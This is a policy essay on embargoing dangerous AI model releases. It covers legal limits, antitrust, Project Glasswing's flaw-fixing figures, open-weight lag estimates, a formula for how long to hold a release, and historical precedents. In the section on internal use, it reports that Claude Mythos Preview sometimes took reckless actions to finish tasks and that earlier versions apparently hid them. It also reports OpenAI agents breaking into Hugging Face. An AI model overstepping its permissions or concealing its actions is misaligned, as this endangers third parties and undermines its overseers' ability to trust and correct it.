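American courts are most suspicious of censorship before publication, known as prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the ban. If publishing a model counts as speech, an embargo could face the same test.

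Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled in the United States. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of encryption software was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules and the question was left open. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech, but upheld a ban on software for copying DVDs because the ban regulated what the code did. A government could defend an embargo on a model with hacking ability in a similar way, by arguing that it is restricting what the model can do to a hospital's computers, for example, regardless of any opinions in the model's output.

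An embargo is easier to defend legally for API access, where a company sells a service, than for open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to study and alter. American law may therefore protect open-weight releases most, even though an embargo makes the most sense for them.

Procedural safeguards can also help a restriction survive a legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, limit any restraint before a court ruling to a short fixed period, and get a prompt decision from a judge. The July FRONTIER bill has most of these features, though the developer would have to start the challenge. MONITOR's requirement of approval for every release looks more vulnerable, as does an informal process that approves customers one by one.

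The closest historical parallel is a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

### Political misuse

An official who can hold a release could also use that power to favour a friendly company, punish a critic, or ask for changes in how a model talks about the president. The worry is not only theoretical, because the Fable 5 order may have been partly a response to Anthropic's attitude. That doesn't prove a political motive, but without written reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a political order from a clumsy one.

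A bad order would be easier to overturn if the law required written findings, limited the permitted grounds to a short list and provided for judicial review. The July FRONTIER bill would also send each order to Congress. These safeguards would not protect a company that gives in to an informal request and never receives an order, so the law should require officials to record those requests too. The safeguards also would not help if a Secretary held back one company's model and ignored an equally dangerous one from a rival. Requiring the same tests for every model above the threshold would at least make this unequal treatment visible.

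Who runs the process also matters. Hashim and Irwin report that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which set the companies' deadlines for hiring auditors. An intelligence chief is used to working in secret and answers directly to the president, so he is poorly suited to making decisions that competitors and customers need to be able to challenge.

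Refusing to give the government any such power would not remove the danger, because the administration has already shown that it can stop a model without one. A narrow law is probably safer than the improvised powers, provided that it replaces them.

### When rivals agree to wait

Developers could avoid much of this by agreeing among themselves to delay dangerous models, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the main sellers to keep a better product off the market looks a lot like one.

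An agreement between AI developers to delay releases may violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association whose members refused to compete on price. The association had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Informal government approval doesn't help much either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity.

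Without an agreement, each company may still decide to delay a release, as Anthropic did in November, and say so publicly. Companies can usually share information about a jailbreak or agree on how to measure its severity, provided they leave out prices and launch dates. The legal risk grows when one developer's delay depends on a promise from another, although such a promise would also make the delay more valuable.

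According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), a bipartisan bill from July would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. The Attorney General could seek a court order against abuse. The bill's formal title refers to sharing information about the risks of frontier models (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). It is much less clear that "responses" would include a joint delay, so companies that wanted one would still need a clearer exemption.

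Such an exemption should be narrow, because three companies allowed to agree on a safe launch date could also use the agreement to protect old products or keep out a fourth company. A public order avoids most of this risk, because a company that obeys it has not made a private bargain with its rivals. If several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, the regulator could delay all their releases on the same evidence and for the same period. Each company would then know that its American competitors were waiting too, without having to ask them.

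## What happens to a model during an embargo?

A dangerous model becomes less dangerous during an embargo only if somebody uses the time to change the model or the things it could attack. In the invented ransomware example, a 60-day hold avoided about $9 million of harm. If repairs made during the hold permanently cut the model's yearly uplift of $56 million by a quarter, they would avoid another $14 million of harm every year.

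The developer controls only the safeguards. Software makers have to fix the flaws that the model would find, and hospitals, banks and agencies have to prepare for more attacks. The developer can therefore have a model ready for release long before these organisations are prepared for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The fullest public record of such work comes from Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a long technical report, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. Its safety framework did not require that decision.

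Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models before long, and it still lacked safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, so it gave the model to defenders first.

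Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could all scan their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first one after 45.

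On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

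That is a sensible rule when places are scarce, because one repair in widely used code protects many people. It also favours organisations that already have good security staff. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually, but only about 200 had them. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work, so partners no longer have to be well known.

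### Nine weeks to a public version

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 22 May, it wrote in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June, it wrote that it had yet to develop such safeguards. One week later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview.

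Anthropic may simply have finished work that was nearly done between those dates. But with Fable 5 it also avoided the hardest part of the problem, telling a defender from an attacker when both ask for the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers requests on some risky topics. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes the requests are harmless. A crude safeguard like this can be ready much sooner than a precise one.

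Anthropic tested the model through internal safety evaluations, internal red teaming and attacks by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that an external programme that paid people to look for weaknesses ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a jailbreak that works across many kinds of request. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower jailbreak, which led the government to take the model offline.

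Anthropic never published the standard it had in mind for the safeguards in April, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met that standard or the company lowered it. They could have checked if Anthropic had published a testable condition on 7 April, such as a maximum number of successful attacks that skilled testers may find in a given number of hours.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic's models identify possible flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of them and privately report the real ones to the software's maintainers, while Anthropic sends other reports directly, without that check. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a fix, and users have to install it. Under Anthropic's version of coordinated disclosure, maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public.

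Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which showed the following on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws the models proposed | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck got a worse result from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. He adds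 that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard's broader count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported in September. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. Garrity's September count includes better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

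Maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws on the stricter count and 12% on the broader one. At roughly 100 patches a month, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take more than three and a half years. This estimate overstates the danger because some of the reports don't require a fix. Anthropic sent more than 60% of them without an outside review, and its models overstate severity. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by November. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

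Even with a generous discount, people can't fix flaws nearly as fast as the models find them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. Giving the model to more searchers during a hold would therefore mostly lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably do more good. Anthropic's usage credits were worth up to 25 times its donations, though partners can also use the model to write patches.

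Those patches need checking too. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how two models repaired six complicated flaws under varying instructions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and stronger models have come out since, but a maintainer who accepts a bad patch may believe the flaw is fixed.

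Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their repairing their own software. The ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing achieved, and outsiders cannot estimate by how much.

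It is also unclear how much harm the unfixed flaws will do. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most may be of little use to criminals, or the patches may have come in time. The count does not cover flaws that are still secret, which are the ones a newly released model could find again.

A regulator deciding whether to end an embargo should ask how many of the serious flaws have been patched and how many users have installed the patches. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of progress because it rises even if nobody is safer.

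### The government clearinghouse

The June executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, a central point that collects reports from many finders and passes them to the people who can fix the flaws.

If three companies' models find the same flaw in the same week, a volunteer gets three differently worded reports and has to work out that they describe one problem. A clearinghouse could instead merge the reports, check that the flaw is real, rank it against the others and send the volunteer a single report. Anthropic found so many duplicates among its own findings that it had to lower three of its published totals in November. Reports from several developers would probably overlap as well.

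This saves maintainers time only if the clearinghouse does the checking. If it just forwards everything faster, the queue gets longer. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that developers must do more themselves, since their models find flaws faster than anyone can sort them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that partly does the opposite, sending reports straight from the model, without human review, to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition is fair, but many important projects will not meet it.

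A government list of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to thieves, and any agency that breaks into foreign computers would be tempted to use it. A short, fixed deadline for telling the maintainer would limit both dangers. The body holding the list could use a ledger like Anthropic's to stay accountable without revealing anything useful to attackers. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. Nobody can work back from the code to the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can check that it matches the code.

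Most institutions only have to install other people's patches, which is simpler than finding or fixing flaws. A hospital can spend less time testing each update, require a second proof of identity at login and keep records that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends such steps because they help even when a particular patch comes late. They require staff and money, though, and an embargo alone won't give a small water company either.

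### How a leak cut the preparation short

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of PHP2Shell got out early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers using AI would strike before repairs were finished. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks.

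Coordinated disclosure works because attackers don't know where to look. A rumour that a program has a serious flaw removes much of that protection, since an attacker with a capable model can search that one program instead of thousands. The patch removes more, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Every site that hasn't yet updated is then exposed, even if the finders were careful.

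An embargo on a model has the same weakness. If a flaw leaks in the third week, defenders no longer have the remaining weeks to fix it, and keeping the model from them may do more harm than good. An embargo order could let the regulator widen partner access as soon as a flaw leaks. The PHP researchers used models from two companies, so a hold on any one developer's model would not have kept those flaws hidden.

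The damage was much smaller than people feared. Some of that may be luck, but a few large sites had the authority and the nerve to restrict access themselves. Institutions can rehearse that kind of decision during a quiet hold.

### Who uses the model in the meantime

A developer can still use a model internally during an embargo on its release. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the system card, dates the first internal deployment to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. The model usually behaved well, but in rare cases it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

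Those incidents did not endanger public users, but they could have harmed Anthropic or an outside company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Internal use also affects competition. If a developer uses an embargoed model to help write the code for its successor, the embargo delays customers more than the developer, and the model that goes on sale may be a stronger one that nobody has prepared for.

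A complete ban on internal use would defeat the purpose of an embargo, because staff have to run the model to test it, build safeguards and repair software. Monitored use also revealed Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. A better rule would allow those tasks and restrict others, above all research on the next model. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before such research is a small, voluntary version of this restriction. Without records of what the model did and for whom, or evaluators inside the company, outsiders would have little chance of detecting a breach.

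A model's weights could also be stolen during a hold, which would give the thief the model without its safeguards while most defenders have no access to it. Partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and did not receive the weights. But serving a model through several cloud companies probably means keeping it in more data centres, and every partner account is another way for an intruder to reach it. A developer can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by keeping fewer copies, limiting how much each account may do and watching for unusual requests. The longer the hold lasts, the longer a thief could use the model while most defenders can't.

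The partners also gain an advantage over everyone who has to wait. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products and compete with firms that did not get the model. JPMorganChase could examine its systems with a tool that most smaller banks lacked. Intelligence agencies with early access also gain an advantage.

Early access also protects partners' customers when the partners make widely used software. Mozilla's repairs, for example, help every Firefox user. Customers benefit less when a bank repairs its internal systems. A regulator could let partners use the model only for defence, require them to report flaws in shared software promptly, publish the admission criteria and reserve places for small organisations that run essential services. It should also be wary of partners' opinions on whether to extend the embargo, since some partners benefit from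 the embargo.

### Why biology would gain less from a short hold

A software company can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines within hours, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from a new pathogen. After scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, it took almost eleven months for regulators to first authorise a fully tested vaccine, even with enormous public funding, and most people waited longer for a dose. Those scientists already knew which virus to work on. Threat modellers might conclude that an AI system could help somebody build a pathogen, but not know which pathogen it would be.

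A biological version of Glasswing might speed up vaccine research by giving researchers early access to the model, but they could not remove people's vulnerability to disease before release the way Mozilla can patch a browser. Better air filtration in public buildings, stocks of protective equipment and early outbreak detection would help against many diseases. These take years to build, and a government could start on them whether or not a model is under embargo.

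A few useful measures might be completed during a short embargo. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, and updating the lists or the checking software can be quick. But getting every supplier to check requests usually takes a law, which may not cover suppliers in other countries.

Safeguards on the model itself are likely to gain the most from an embargo. VKTR reports that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 because it feared giving real help to well-resourced attackers. In effect, it kept an embargo on those subjects alone. A partial embargo like this works only while the weights stay private, but it can last much longer than one on the whole model because it doesn't affect programmers and office workers. Biologists do lose a great deal, and some of them work on defences,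 so they would need vetted access to the full model, much as security teams have.

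## How long could an embargo last?

An embargo is useful until the protective work no longer reduces the danger fast enough to justify the wait, or until someone else offers the same capability without effective safeguards. For hacking, tests from 2026 suggest that open-weight models catch up with the best closed models in about four to seven months. A company could repair much of its own software in that time, but most volunteer maintainers could not do the same for theirs.

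### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag overlap. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

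Those figures describe general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks in June 2026 as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks, it did as well as a closed model from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has broadly held since July.

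The US government's testers estimated a longer lag for general ability. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest and shortest estimate.

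| Estimate | Ability | Lag of a leading open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
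| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days a month later |

People proposed 14, 30 or 90 days for government review in Washington. Only the 90-day period is longer than the shortest lag in the table.

### Why the estimates differ

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November with a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so the catch-up time for Fable 5.1 was 64 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. A closed model slightly stronger than Fable 5.1 would still have been ahead.

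For each day in the period it studies, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resamples the test results many times and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. This low threshold favours the open-weight model, and the lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is just under seven months of progress. Six months therefore looks like a better guide than four.

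CAISI borrows a method from school exams, where a student's ability and a question's difficulty go on the same scale. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then looks for an older American model with the same ability. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time.

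The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the statistics. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight, partly because it used private tests. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 tests and also found a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). Developers can tune a model to a public test. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low for this reason, and because the leading companies do not release all of their best models.

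Small differences in scores can also hide long lags. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. But strong models now score close together on many tests because the tests have become too easy. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on one set of hard science questions, but they scored 32% and 71% on a hacking test.

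The length of an embargo prompted by hacking ability should be based on how far other countries lag in hacking, rather than in general ability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

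### One model, several catch-up times

The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, there are three possible dates on which others caught up:

| Standard | Model | Days after 7 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closed rival on general sale, slightly behind on Epoch's hacking index | GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| An open-weight model that sometimes completes AISI's easier network attack | Kimi K3 | 111, if Moonshot published the weights on its planned date |
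| An open-weight model comparable to the later Mythos 5 on harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its launch didn't give every criminal what Anthropic was withholding. But after the launch, Anthropic's hold protected people only as well as OpenAI's filters worked. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result on another test, on which every model scored zero at the end of 2025. By the summer, Kimi K3 could solve some of that test's tasks, but much less reliably than the best closed models.

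An attacker can rerun an unreliable model, especially if it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. When an open-weight model starts to succeed occasionally, a regulator should therefore take this as a warning that the embargo has little time left, but should not assume that the embargo is already pointless.

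Some attackers don't benefit on the first day, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### What distillation does to the catch-up time

Followers stay close behind the leading developers despite having far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. This takes less computing power than discovering good answers by trial and error, and a customer account is enough to get the stronger model's answers.

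Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using US models to train Chinese ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw this as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

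If followers depended entirely on distillation, they could start catching up only after the embargo ended, because they could not copy a model they could not use. If they didn't depend on distillation at all, the embargo would not delay them.

Kimi K3 offers some evidence for both possibilities. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The news site The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and work as an agent, which would explain why Kimi K3 scored well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Fable's safeguards would have kept many of the most useful hacking answers out of the training data. But Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out, which left Moonshot very little time to collect answers and train on them.

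Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, a method that requires only computing power and good exercises, not an American model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also reached the level of Mythos 5 within five months, although only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Moonshot could have learned something from Fable, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so this is not a clean test either. On balance, a regulator should expect an embargo to slow followers a little in general ability and hardly at all in hacking.

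Limits on bulk queries could slow distillation, and they can stay in place after the embargo ends. Partners' accounts need them too, because one careless partner could give a follower the access the embargo was meant to prevent.

### A simple formula

Suppose a newly trained model can find flaws in many computer systems. As defenders fix these systems, the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ (tau) means slower repairs. If τ is 60 days, 37% of systems are still exposed after 60 days and 14% after 120. Releasing the model while every system is exposed would cause H dollars of extra harm a day, and each day of delay costs c dollars in lost benefits.

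Waiting one more day on day t avoids H × e^(−t/τ) of harm and costs c. The hold should end when the two are equal:

**H × e^(−t/τ) = c, so t = τ × ln(H/c)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If H is smaller than c, even the first day of waiting loses more than it saves, so the best hold is zero. The hold should never outlast the catch-up time, because after that attackers can use somebody else's model and further delay prevents no harm.

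With invented values of 60 days for τ, $10 million for H and $3 million for c, the best hold is 60 × ln(3.33), or about 72 days. Adding up the costs for different lengths gives this:

| Length of hold | Cost of delay | Harm after release | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $600 million | $600 million |
| 45 days | $135 million | $283 million | $418 million |
| 72 days | $216 million | $181 million | $397 million |
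| 120 days | $360 million | $81 million | $441 million |
| 365 days | $1,095 million | $1 million | $1,096 million |

If a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model after 45 days, the best hold is 45 days. Continuing to day 72 would cost another $81 million and prevent nothing.

If repairs take twice as long, the best hold doubles to 144 days, whereas doubling the harm adds only 42 days. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in H, but the formula is still imprecise because expert estimates of harm can differ by a factor of ten. The best hold is 210 days if H is $100 million and zero if H is $1 million.

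In the earlier invented ransomware example, the uplift was $56 million a year, or about $150,000 a day. That would not justify delaying a popular model by even one day. On this reasoning, embargoes make sense only for models that could do much more damage than that, or that cost very little to delay.

Which of the two limits applies depends on how quickly code is fixed. For a company that fixes its own code within weeks, the formula gives a hold well below the catch-up time. Open-source maintainers were clearing Anthropic's reports at a rate that implies a τ of more than three and a half years. The formula would then give a hold of more than four years, but the hold would end long before that, at the catch-up time.

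### What the formula leaves out

Some systems never get repaired, such as a hospital machine whose maker has gone out of business. If 30% of systems stay exposed for good, the daily harm in the example never falls below $3 million, so the hold never ends under the formula. A sensible rule for a temporary embargo can therefore unintentionally produce a permanent one. Biological risks raise the same problem in a stronger form. Only the catch-up time, or a decision to accept the remaining harm, would end such a hold.

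The formula also uses a fixed repair speed, whatever the regulator does. Giving trusted partners access to the model should speed up repairs, and it also makes delay less harmful because some of the most valuable users no longer have to wait. An embargo without partner access could slow repairs enough to defeat its own purpose. After a release, however, fear may make people install patches faster than they would have during a quiet embargo.

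H is an average, so a government might accept a longer hold than the formula gives in order to avoid a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The exposed share also doesn't really fall towards zero, because the next model will find flaws that this one missed. With a stronger model arriving every few months, defenders may still be fixing the flaws found by one model when the next finds more.

Nobody knows the catch-up time in advance either, but a regulator doesn't need to guess it exactly. In the example, it could plan for 72 days, test each new open-weight model on release, and end the hold early if one reaches the same level.

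That would require testing other countries' models quickly, which AISI and CAISI have shown they can do. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch and before the planned release of its weights.

The limit also depends on where the trailing developers are based. In early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers also respected an embargo, it could therefore last nearly three months longer before an open-weight model caught up with the embargoed model in general ability.

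### What a day of delay costs

The developer's lost revenue is the easiest part of c to measure, but it overstates the loss to society. A customer who cannot buy the new model will usually use an older one or a competitor's and lose only the difference in value, while the developer loses the whole sale. The developer will therefore argue for a shorter hold than the public interest requires, even if it reports its accounts honestly.

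Other losses don't appear in any accounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would help doctors and drug researchers save 1,000 lives a year. A 72-day hold would lead to about 200 more deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, which adds to a regulator's tendency to be too cautious.

The delay for customers also depends on whether the developer keeps working during an embargo. If it trains the next model on schedule, customers stay about 72 days behind, however many models the government holds. If each hold also postpones the next model, five holds of 72 days put customers almost a year behind. That would be a strong reason to allow some internal research during an embargo, although that research is also what made people worry about internal use.

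An embargo on one subject can reduce c far more than it reduces H. If only 5% of a model's legitimate use involves the dangerous subject, blocking it might cost $150,000 a day instead of $3 million. With the same H and τ, the formula then gives 252 days instead of 72, but this works only if users can't get around the block.

### How other fields set their clocks

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long software makers should have to fix a flaw before it is made public. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days, plus up to 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install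 the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

The 90-day deadline balances the time a competent company needs to fix a flaw against the risk that somebody else finds it. The deadline is also meant to pressure software makers, and it seems to work. By 2020, Project Zero reported that makers fixed about 98% of its findings on time. The seven-day rule follows the same logic as the limit in the formula, since secrecy protects much less once attackers have the capability.

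AI is making parts of this schedule too slow. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks when the fixes were visible in the browser's public source code but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A deadline that counts a flaw as fixed when programmers finish the fix, rather than when users have the update, now leaves a dangerous gap.

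The Spectre and Meltdown flaws needed a much longer embargo. They were in the design of most modern processors and let one program read another's secret data. Project Zero told the chip makers on 1 June 2017. Chip, operating system, browser and cloud companies all had to change their products together, so they agreed to publish nothing until 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out the reason, so the companies had to publish on 3 January, after 216 days.

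Large companies managed to keep the flaws secret for seven months, but only just. Other research teams had independently found the same flaws by then, so in one sense the hold had outlasted its catch-up time, though none of those teams was a known attacker. Some smaller firms that had not been told had to improvise. The work was also unfinished when the embargo ended. Later that month, Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made computers restart unexpectedly.

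By contrast, the 2012 pause in bird-flu research was planned for 60 days but lasted just over a year. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That January, 39 scientists announced a voluntary pause in such work to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

Sixty days was a guess at how long a discussion would take. The pause's actual length depended on how long governments needed to decide on safety rules for the laboratories, which the scientists could not control. The scientists ended the pause in January 2013, except in countries that had not yet decided, including the United States. The pause had stopped new experiments, but knowledge still spread because both teams published their papers in full in May and June 2012.

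In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some research of this kind until it had a new policy for reviewing it. The pause had no set end date and lasted more than three years.

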